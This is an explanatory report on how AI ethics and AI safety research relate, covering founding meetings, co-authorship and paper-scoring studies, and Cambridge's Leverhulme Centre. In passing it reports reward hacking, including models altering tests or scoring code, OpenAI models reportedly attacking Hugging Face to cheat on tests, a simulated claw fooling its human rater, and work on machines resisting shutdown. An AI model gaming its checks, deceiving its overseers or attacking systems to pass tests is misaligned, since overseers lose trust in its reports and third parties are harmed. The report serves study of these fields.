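# Researchers and research centres that worked across AI ethics and AI safety

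## AI ethics, AI safety and what counts as working across them

AI ethics and AI safety are research fields concerned with the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Researchers in AI ethics study fairness, accountability, transparency and social harm, mostly in systems that people already use. Researchers in AI safety study how AI systems, especially very capable ones, could fail or escape human control, and how to prevent this. The fields developed separately, with their own founding texts, meetings and funders, and most researchers publish in only one. Since about 2015, a handful of university centres, several teams inside AI companies and some individual researchers have worked in both.

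AI ethics and AI safety differ in their vocabulary and remedies. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. They found racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and lack of recourse (having no way to contest an automated decision) almost only in the ethics papers. Catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoor" attacks and errors on inputs unlike the training data were almost as specific to the safety papers. Ethics researchers involve affected people in the design of a system or demand openness from the institution running it, while safety researchers examine the inner workings of models to see how they compute an answer. Both groups worry about unexplained decisions, bad benchmarks and weak governance.

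### A case from each field

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known AI ethics study, examined software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection of faces that researchers used to test such software and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru then built a collection balanced by gender and skin type and ran three commercial products on it. The products misclassified darker-skinned women most often, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

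A high overall accuracy score can hide a gap like that. If a product errs on 1% of lighter faces and 20% of darker ones, it still scores about 95% on a test set with four lighter faces for every darker one.

The problem has persisted beyond those products. British police run around 25,000 face searches a month against about 19 million custody images. In December 2025, the Home Office admitted in its *Summary* (2025) of independent tests that the algorithm was, in limited circumstances, more likely to return wrong matches for some demographic groups. When the testers also tried a lower setting, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Officers check every match by eye, so a false match does not necessarily lead to a false arrest,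 and the Home Office has bought a replacement.

The safety example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent, a program, tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and these points were the agent's reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, without ever finishing. It outscored human players by 20% on average. DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to the intermediate rewards that designers add to help an agent learn, because here they changed which behaviour earned the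 most reward.

Clark and Amodei called the episode harmless and amusing, but later cases have been less so. The evaluation group METR tested the leading models of 2025 on programming and research tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models attacked the software repository Hugging Face and other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

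### Proxies, fairness, alignment and human feedback

The boat's score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people care about. Nearly all machine learning relies on proxies. As Rogero points out, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing tests stand in for working code. Proxies often work well until a system optimises them hard. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office-cleaning robot whose designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain to earn the reward. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: once people make a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure.

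Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether a system's decisions or errors fall unjustly on some groups, and of how to measure and correct this. Measuring it is difficult because a developer could equalise the overall error rate across groups, or only the rate of false alarms, or only the rate of missed cases, and a system can pass on one measure while failing on another. The results also depend on the system's settings. If a face-search operator accepts weaker matches, the search will find more of the right people and more of the wrong ones, and the extra wrong ones may come mostly from one group. Any single fairness score is therefore a proxy for just treatment.

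Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its designers, its users or society intend, but this definition doesn't settle which of the three should prevail when they conflict. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers tend to treat alignment as a problem of control, or how to get a system to do what someone wants. Ethics researchers tend to treat it as a problem of justice, and ask whose wants those are. A company could solve the control problem but not the justice problem if it fully controlled a system that served its shareholders at the expense of everyone else. It could also have a fair and widely accepted set of goals that no engineer knows how to instil.

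Training from human feedback is the technique in which the two questions meet most visibly. In its common form it has three steps:

1. People look at several outputs from a model and mark which they prefer.
2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences.
3. They adjust the first model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

The appeal of human feedback is that nobody has to write down a formula for good behaviour. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from circling, since anyone watching could see that it was not racing. Amodei and colleagues added that careful human judgement is too expensive to supply at every step of training, so the system has to learn from a few careful judgements and many cheap approximations.

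But the reward model is also a proxy, and so are the raters' impressions. Rogero describes an early experiment in which a simulated claw, meant to grasp a ball, learned to hover in front of it so that the human observer thought it had succeeded. A safety researcher will ask how to detect this, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask who the raters were and whether people unlike them would have agreed. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) complain that this technique treats the human as a training signal and never as the subject of the research.

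### Founding texts and meetings, 2014 to 2018

Bo and colleagues trace both fields to technology ethics, the sociology of science and technology, and safety engineering. They also trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that superhuman machines might end humanity. The two fields became organised in the mid-2010s, and their first meetings took place three weeks apart.

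On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop in Montreal, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML), at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). Their abstract built on a White House review of "big data", which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. The organisers asked how to remove discriminatory bias from a classifier while keeping it accurate, and which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful. In mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), one participant was delighted that the event had happened, having known of nobody interested in these questions in 2011.

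On 2 January 2015 a different group met in private in San Juan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records the programme. The institute, a think tank founded the year before, shared the costs and organisation with Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether machine intelligence might suddenly advance beyond its makers' control. Another session, on law and ethics, covered driverless cars, liability and military systems, but no session title or description mentioned discrimination. The meeting led to a public letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) put the early signatories at over 70, and the total later passed 8,000, according to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020).

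Two of the people in San Juan, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, went on to co-write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became the field's working agenda. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from a badly chosen objective or a careless learning process. Amodei and colleagues sorted these into five problems and illustrated each with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster than going round it (side effects), or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without asking the owner every time (scalable oversight). It should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean (safe exploration), and habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

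"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) deliberately avoids superintelligence scenarios on the grounds that they invite imprecise speculation. It also states, "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", but treats these topics as a separate class of problem and leaves them out.

New organisations followed quickly. Belfield lists OpenAI (December 2015), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (August 2016), Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (October 2016), the Algorithmic Justice League (November 2016), DeepMind Ethics & Society (October 2017) and the AI Now Institute (November 2017). He groups them under the heading "Ethics and safety", as the work of a single AI community. Belfield worked at CSER, and not everyone at these organisations would have recognised the community he described.

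Two conferences followed in one month. The first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) opened in New Orleans on 1 February 2018 and sold out at over 300 registrations, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). The call for papers from ACM SIGAI, the computing society's AI group, listed "Value alignment" and "Controlling AI" alongside fairness and transparency. Many of the people involved had also taken part in the San Juan meeting. Francesca Rossi, who had helped to organise that meeting, chaired the AI part of the programme, and Huw Price, another participant, chaired the philosophy part. The Future of Life Institute was a sponsor.

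On 23 and 24 February the FAT/ML group held its own conference, FAT*, at New York University, with Barocas as general chair. The organisers of the conference, known since 2020 as ACM FAccT, expected more than 450 people. The programme had 17 papers, including *Gender Shades*. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook and the software firm H2O.ai funded the conference.

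### Three ways of working across the fields

"Working across" AI ethics and AI safety can describe a person, an organisation or a problem. A person works across the two fields by publishing substantial research in both; a passing citation or a signature on an open letter is not enough. An organisation does so by employing researchers from both. A problem counts when it draws in people from both fields because neither can settle it alone.

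The first AIES conference brought alignment and fairness researchers into the same room, but its format did not require them to discuss each other's work. According to AIES's *Program Guide* (2018), four papers on value alignment ran from 10:15 to 11:15 on the Friday morning. They included Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", about whether a machine that is learning what its user wants will let that user switch it off. Four papers on bias and fairness followed in the same hotel room at 11:15, including one on reducing unintended bias in software that classifies text. The economist Jason Furman chaired both sessions. Each ended with a twenty-minute panel of that session's own authors, so the two groups held separate discussions. Some of them shared a poster session that morning and may well have talked there.

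A research centre can employ a philosopher of existential risk and a scholar of discrimination for years without producing any work that needed both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence". They grant that it lets people with deep disagreements form a coalition and face regulators together, but they think work between the fields goes undone and time is lost when one group reinvents what the other already has.

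A computer scientist can publish on fair lending one year and on robust robots the next without working on any problem that connects the two fields. Researchers in the two fields can also study the same problem without knowing of each other. Rogero mentions software trained to spot pneumonia in chest scans. It had partly learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. He classes this as reward hacking. A fairness researcher could start from the same result and ask which patients got the worse diagnoses.

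Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the most direct contact between the two fields in value alignment, in papers that apply a safety method such as reward modelling to an ethical question such as whose values a system should embody. Their count also shows how hard it is to label work as ethics or safety. They classed everything in the AIES proceedings as ethics, which is a reasonable rule for sorting thousands of documents but puts Carey's paper about switching machines off on the ethics side. For a single centre or career, it is safer to look at what people did than at where the work appeared.

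The same questions therefore apply to each case that follows. Who paid, and did the funder prefer one field? Whom did the organisation hire, and for which jobs? What paper, dataset, test, policy or other work did those people produce together that they would not have produced separately? Who used it, and did they include anyone in the other field? If the arrangement has ended, did it finish its work, lose its funding, or split between the two fields it was meant to connect?

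## How often researchers cross between the two fields

Estimates of how much research crosses between AI ethics and AI safety range from under 2% to about half, because researchers have used very different criteria for what counts. Most of the numbers come from two studies. Roytburg and Miller, in a paper first released in December 2025, studied co-authorship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in 2026, scored how far papers from each field discuss the other. Both studies found the fields mostly separate. Roytburg and Miller also argue that a small elite of authors connects the fields and that the connection would collapse without them, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

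### How papers and authors got their labels

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine are general venues for machine learning or language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which is a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing", and kept every paper that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords identified 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also flagged 41% of unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics. The researchers therefore used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether each paper was mainly about AI ethics or AI safety, based on its title and abstract. This cut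 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two human annotators checked a sample of 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

Roytburg and Miller reused the keywords to label the surviving papers. A paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by all its matches, so three safety keywords and one ethics keyword give 0.75. They called a paper "pure safety" if it scored 1, "pure ethics" if it scored 0 and "mixed" if it scored in between. Only 609 papers (9.5%) were mixed. They then scored authors the same way, pooling each person's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) were mixed.

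Half of the repeat authors are mixed, although fewer than a tenth of the papers are, because a single paper can be enough to make an author mixed. Someone with one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper counts as mixed, and so does someone with nineteen safety papers and a twentieth that mentions hate speech. Some of the keywords are also very loose. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in many kinds of empirical work, so a fairness researcher could count as mixed because she described how she validated a dataset. The 51% is therefore a poor estimate of how many repeat authors have substantial published work in both fields, and is closer to the share who have used the other field's vocabulary at least once.

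### What 83.1% homophily means

Homophily is the share of collaborations that link people of the same group. Suppose a network has ten links, each joining two people who have written a paper together. Five links join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Eight of the ten links are within a field, so homophily is 80%. The figure for each field alone is lower because the two links between fields are included in both fields' totals. Safety researchers take part in seven links, five of them (71%) with each other. Ethics researchers take part in five, three of them (60%) with each other.

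Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall in the real network, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. To see what chance would produce, they compared it with two kinds of randomised network, known as null models, and ran each 1,000 times. The label shuffle kept every link but reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The rewiring kept each person's number of co-authors but randomised who those co-authors were. The real network was significantly more divided than either. With two fields of roughly these sizes, about half of the links made without regard to field would connect people in the same field, far below the observed 83.1%.

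Roytburg and Miller must have counted at least some mixed authors, who have published in both fields, as safety or ethics people. They describe the collaborations as links between authors who focus exclusively on one field, yet 16.9% of the links crossed between fields. Under their own definitions, exclusive authors could not form such links, because anyone who shares a paper with a pure safety author has at least one pure safety paper and so can't be a pure ethics author. The three percentages fit this reading, since they agree with one another if every 100 links consist of about 47 within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 across. High homophily and a mixed majority can then both be true, because most collaborators lean towards the same field and many of them have also published in the other.

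The method raises the number because a joint paper counts towards each co-author's score. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of each person's record is the same, so they will tend to get the same label. Neither null model corrects for this, because both break the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels.

Large teams also create many links. A paper with 50 authors produces 1,225 pairs of co-authors, compared with one pair for a paper by one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students of co-authorship in 200 safety papers, gives each link less weight the more authors a paper has. Roytburg and Miller instead weighted links by the number of joint papers.

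They also built a second network, which links papers that share an author, and it looks less divided. Its homophily was 71.2%. Of the links involving a safety paper, 46.5% led to another safety paper and the rest led to an ethics paper. Researchers who publish in both fields create these crossing links, and one person with five papers in each field accounts for 25 of them. A fairly small number of prolific researchers could therefore produce this result, but it still helps correct the picture of two sealed communities.

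### Steps between researchers

Two researchers who have never written together but share a co-author are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller calculated the shortest path through co-authors between pairs of authors and counted how many pairs were connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps allowed | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
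| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random. Roytburg and Miller take this shortfall as confirmation of the schism. The shortfall is statistically significant, but even fewer ethics–ethics pairs (15.0%) connect within five steps. Much of the apparent distance between the fields may therefore reflect the sparseness of the ethics network. At seven steps, the rate for safety–ethics pairs is one percentage point below the within-field average, which is not a significant difference.

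The 21.5% benchmark is also higher than the five-step average for pairs inside a field (19.3%), which is strange because it should be close to the average for all pairs. The most likely explanation is that the shuffle assigned field labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and more co-authors. If so, part of the shortfall comes from the difference between specialists and well-connected generalists, and has little to do with ethics and safety.

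### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields extremely fragile. Their main evidence is that the top 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and that this share falls to zero when the 100 best-connected authors are removed. The comparison networks change how both numbers can be interpreted.

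| Authors removed | Top 1%: real network | Top 1%: shuffled labels | Top 1%: rewired | Top 5%: real network | Top 5%: shuffled labels | Top 5%: rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With the labels shuffled, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors. Only about five percentage points depend on which field those people belong to. *What holds AI safety together?* found something similar within AI safety alone. Fewer than 10% of the authors it studied had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lay on the shortest paths between others.

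Once the leading authors are removed, no path can run through them, so the result is zero, as it is in both comparison networks. This doesn't mean that safety and ethics researchers have lost contact. In *Closing the Gap*, a blog post about the study, bradleclerc mistakenly reports that without the top 1% "the connectivity between the two communities drops to zero". The mistake is easy to make because Roytburg and Miller themselves write of connectivity plummeting.

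Roytburg and Miller also say that the decline is much faster than in the null models, but for the top 5% it is slower. After 200 removals, their share has fallen by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the shuffled one and 59 in the rewired one. A proper test of fragility would count how many safety–ethics pairs lose every path between them, which the share of paths running through prominent people does not show. They kept the same claim when the paper was published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) in July 2026.

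Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, so prominent researchers account for a disproportionate share of the crossing between the two fields. But those 400 authors make up almost 9% of the network, which is many more people than a handful of brokers.

### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a much stricter test. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, whether it is friendly or hostile to them. "Integration" is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one frame. Using the other field's tools does not raise the engagement score, so an ethics paper about training from human feedback gets a 1 for engagement unless it also discusses what safety researchers think. A technical paper that combines a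 fairness metric with a robustness technique scores low on integration.

Combining high and low scores on the two scales gives four modes. One is the compartmentalized coexistence described earlier, in which each side works on its own agenda.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 1,700 | about 1,700 | 3,392 |
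| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |

Of the 3,555 papers, 95.4% were classified as disengagement and only 59 (1.7%) as critical bridging, which means facing the disagreements between the fields while looking for work they can do together. Most of the confrontational papers came from AI ethics and most of the bridging papers from AI safety, but both groups are so small that reclassifying a few papers would change these proportions.

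"Disengagement" is a poorly chosen label because it implies intent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but under the scoring instructions it depends only on whether a paper mentions the other field. A paper on mislabelled training data that never mentions AI ethics therefore gets the same label as one whose author ignores the subject out of contempt.

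The choice of papers also matters, because it probably makes the fields look further apart. The ethics papers are everything published at AIES and FAccT since 2018. Safety has no comparable pair of conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined 383 papers from an earlier review of theirs with about 1,400 gathered from individual researchers and the websites of 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Research and Meta. These organisations do a lot of general machine learning. The papers listed as examples of safety research include "Consistency Models", an OpenAI paper on generating images quickly, where nobody would expect to find a position on AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work whose authors call it "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is, as they acknowledge, a natural place to look for links between the two fields.

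Human reviewers checked the model's scores on 272 papers. Final agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. That is respectable for this kind of judgement, but it leaves the counts for the rare modes uncertain. If the model misclassified 1% of the 3,392 papers it labelled disengaged, 34 of them belong in other modes, which is more than half the number of bridging papers.

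### Where their subjects overlap

The two fields share several subjects, though they rarely mention each other. For the first version of the study, one of the two researchers sorted the titles and abstracts by the risks they addressed. Researchers in both fields worry about unexplained decisions, but ethics researchers tend to ask whether people affected by a decision get an explanation they can act on, and safety researchers whether engineers can monitor and control what a model is doing. Both fields also study distributional shift, but safety researchers mostly look for a loss of accuracy and ethics researchers for a loss of fairness. Jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, used to be a safety topic and now appears at ethics conferences too.

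Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then examined the 163 papers outside the disengaged group more closely. The most common theme was that claims about a system's safety need better evidence, which came up in 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers warned that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only detect the word "not". Another common theme was that safeguards can interfere with one another. For example, a DeepMind-led paper from 2021 noted that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased models against marginalised groups.

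Most of this shared work concerns values and governance, and technical work on robustness hardly ever engaged with the other field. Papers that engaged with the other field raised discrimination as a risk more often than papers that did not (42–50% against 35%), but they offered fairness methods less often (18–25% against 30%). These differences were not individually statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so they are only suggestive.

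There are some signs that the two fields are converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned papers' titles and abstracts into numerical representations of their meaning and found that the fields grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the ethics average. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

### How much safety research concerns present systems

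Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) collected the 383 papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* to test the idea that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers they found by following references from eleven influential works, and screened nearly 2,800 candidates down to 383.

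They sorted the results into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when someone mislabels the training examples or corrupts the images. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers on machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and the few that discussed existential risk directly. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh, a philosopher whose own work spans both fields, argues that equating safety with preventing extinction sidelines the engineers who are already repairing brittle systems and makes practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction.

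The review shows that a large body of peer-reviewed safety work concerns systems people can test now, but it can't establish what proportion of all safety research does. A search for "robust" was bound to bring in a lot of papers on noisy data, and many of the people who wrote them may not have considered themselves AI safety researchers. The review also largely missed preprints and excluded online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps.

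The apparent amount of crossing also depends on how broadly AI safety is defined. If the field includes everyone who makes classifiers robust, it has many specialists with no particular reason to discuss ethics, and the proportion who cross falls. If it includes only those concerned with very capable AI, the field is much smaller and its disagreements with AI ethics are far more likely to come up.

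### What author lists and texts leave out

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because it is direct evidence of collaboration, and they accept that it misses influence. If a fairness researcher redesigned her experiments after reading "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", that influence would not show up in their network. Researchers can also read, review, teach and argue with one another for years without writing a paper together. Citations would catch some of this, but a citation can be an endorsement, an attack or a courtesy, and *What holds AI safety together?* avoids them for that reason.

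The influence of conversations is even harder to trace. An engineer may change a test after talking to an ethicist and never mention it in print. Roytburg and Miller's data excludes technical reports and preprints, which makes company teams especially hard to see. A policy team that persuades its employer to delay a product might not appear at all.

The texts also don't show why researchers stay in their own field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that private funding, lobbying and social differences between the communities may be the main causes of the hostility between them, but they did not study these factors. A safety paper that ignores ethics might come from someone who considers ethics a distraction, or from someone who would have liked to work on both but couldn't find a grant or job that allowed it.

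## Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The University of Cambridge opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in October 2016, with ten years of funding and a remit that covered both the short-term and long-term effects of AI. CFI could hire researchers who would work across AI ethics and AI safety if they were paid to, a group that can't be identified from co-authorship counts.

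### A proposal from the existential risk centre

CFI began on the safety side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the proposal at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where he was then executive director, with support from CRASSH, the university's humanities research centre. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had invited bids from scholars with disruptive ideas. It chose four new centres, according to Trinity College, Cambridge, and gave CFI £10 million.

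Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that CFI would build on the agenda of the San Juan meeting and put the long-term safety of AI at its core. He also promised a broader remit than the focus on catastrophe and superintelligence at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). His near-term example was lethal autonomous weapons, and he did not mention discrimination. CSER's press release, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), promised research on challenges "both short and long term".

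Most of the founders were known for their interest in very capable AI. The philosopher Huw Price directed the centre, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Nick Bostrom led the Oxford branch, Stuart Russell the Berkeley branch, and the roboticist Murray Shanahan the branch at Imperial College London. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the money would help his own Future of Humanity Institute expand, so part of the grant supported an existing safety group.

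Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten postdoctoral jobs across the four universities. The length of the grant mattered to him as well as its size, because he wanted talented people to be able to plan a lasting career in the subject. He also hoped to raise more durable funding before the ten-year grant ended.

### Ten projects, then programmes

CFI started with separate projects and had ten by the time Price wrote *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Each had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. One project studied how to align AI reliably with human values, and another studied how to make machine learning fair and its decisions understandable. Others concerned democracy and the stories people tell about AI. The early projects thus gave alignment and fairness equal standing, although the founding announcement had not.

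The managers of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence later grouped its projects into programmes. The Centre lists five, including one on innovation and creative work. Most of the research relevant to this report came from the other four.

| Programme | Subject | Director, at first or for some years |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of Intelligence | How the minds of machines, humans and other animals compare | Marta Halina, philosopher of science |
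| AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) | How to make the long-term development of AI safe and beneficial | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| AI: Narratives and Justice | How culture shapes AI, and what this means for social justice | Sarah Dillon, literary scholar |
| AI: Trust and Society | How to preserve fairness, accountability and democracy where people use AI now | Adrian Weller, machine learning researcher |

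This division largely reproduced the border between AI ethics and AI safety inside one building. CFI ran AI:FAR jointly with CSER, according to the Trust & Technology Initiative, a Cambridge network. AI:FAR's staff looked for developments in AI that might have extreme or long-lasting effects, worked out what could be done about them and took the results to governments and companies. But the group's work went beyond safety. Its *Governance, ethics and responsible innovation* also covers how to turn ethical principles into practice and how to bring Asian thinkers into the discussion.

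CFI also had funding from outside the Leverhulme Trust. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives* records a grant of $229,960 to Kanta Dihal, a literary scholar at CFI, for work from December 2018 to July 2021. She was to study how cultures outside Europe and the United States imagine AI.

### Malicious uses of AI

The best-known work from the safety side is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues. According to AI:FAR's *Academic papers*, four Cambridge researchers (Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Haydn Belfield and Simon Beard) worked on it with OpenAI, Bostrom's institute and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

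The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The participants considered what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. They divided the threats into digital, physical and political ones and wrote short fictional scenarios for each. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same model that a finance ministry uses. The robot joins the ministry's machines and cleans alongside them until it recognises the minister's face, then explodes.

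Brundage, Avin and colleagues predicted three changes. Familiar attacks would become cheaper and so more common. A fraudster who once had to research each victim before writing a convincing email could have software do it for thousands. New attacks would become possible, such as imitating someone's voice. Attacks would also become better targeted and harder to trace. The group urged researchers to think about misuse before publishing and to adopt practices from computer security, where people who find a flaw often warn the maker before telling the public.

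These expert forecasts had no probabilities attached, so they are hard to grade strictly. Tailored phishing and cloned voices have since become ordinary tools of fraud, which counts in the report's favour. The report was about people who use a working system to do harm, which was not the focus of either founding agenda. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was about accidents, and the first FAT/ML workshop was about discrimination. The political part of the report, on government surveillance and propaganda, came closest to the concerns of AI ethics.

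### Tensions between principles

CFI's main contribution to AI ethics policy was *Ethical and Societal Implications of Algorithms, Data, and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in which Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Dihal and Stephen Cave reviewed the academic and policy literature and set out a roadmap for research. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, paid for the work.

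By then many companies and governments had published lists of principles, most of which called for fairness, privacy and benefit to humanity. Whittlestone and her co-authors thought such lists achieved little on their own. People meant different things by the same word, and nobody could say what to do when two principles conflicted. There was also little evidence about what the technology could do and what the public wanted from it.

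They proposed that researchers study the conflicts directly, starting with four:

- Algorithms may make decisions more accurate while treating some people unfairly.
- Personal data can improve services at the expense of privacy and autonomy.
- Personalised services may weaken solidarity between citizens.
- Automation may make life more convenient but also undermine people's dignity and their chance to develop their abilities.

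Insurance illustrates the third conflict. If an insurer predicts each customer's risk precisely, healthy people pay less, but the sick lose the protection of a shared pool.

The roadmap also distinguishes conflicts that nobody can avoid from those that better technology or more money could remove. For instance, if an engineer can reduce an unfair error rate by collecting better data, accuracy and fairness do not really compete. Where they do compete, someone has to make a choice and defend it in public. The method would work equally well for a dispute about AI safety, but the roadmap's four conflicts come from the ethics of present uses of AI.

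### Race and the idea of intelligence

Cave and Dihal turned from policy to culture in "The Whiteness of AI" (2020), which examined humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock pictures, and films and television. They found that people mostly portray intelligent machines as White, in colour, features or voice. When they searched for images of AI, all the non-abstract results had European features or were literally white.

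They offered three explanations. White designers may treat their own race as the default. Racist traditions associate intelligence, professional skill and power with White people, so a machine with these traits is imagined as White. And some stories about a life of leisure served by machines leave out people of colour. The University of Cambridge described the last point as the removal of people of colour from "humanity's visions of its high-tech future".

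Cave and Dihal made a strong case that the pattern exists but a weaker one about its effects. They interpreted chosen examples, as scholars of culture usually do, rather than a random sample. They argued that such images could discourage people of colour from careers in AI and so help keep its workforce White, but they did not measure this.

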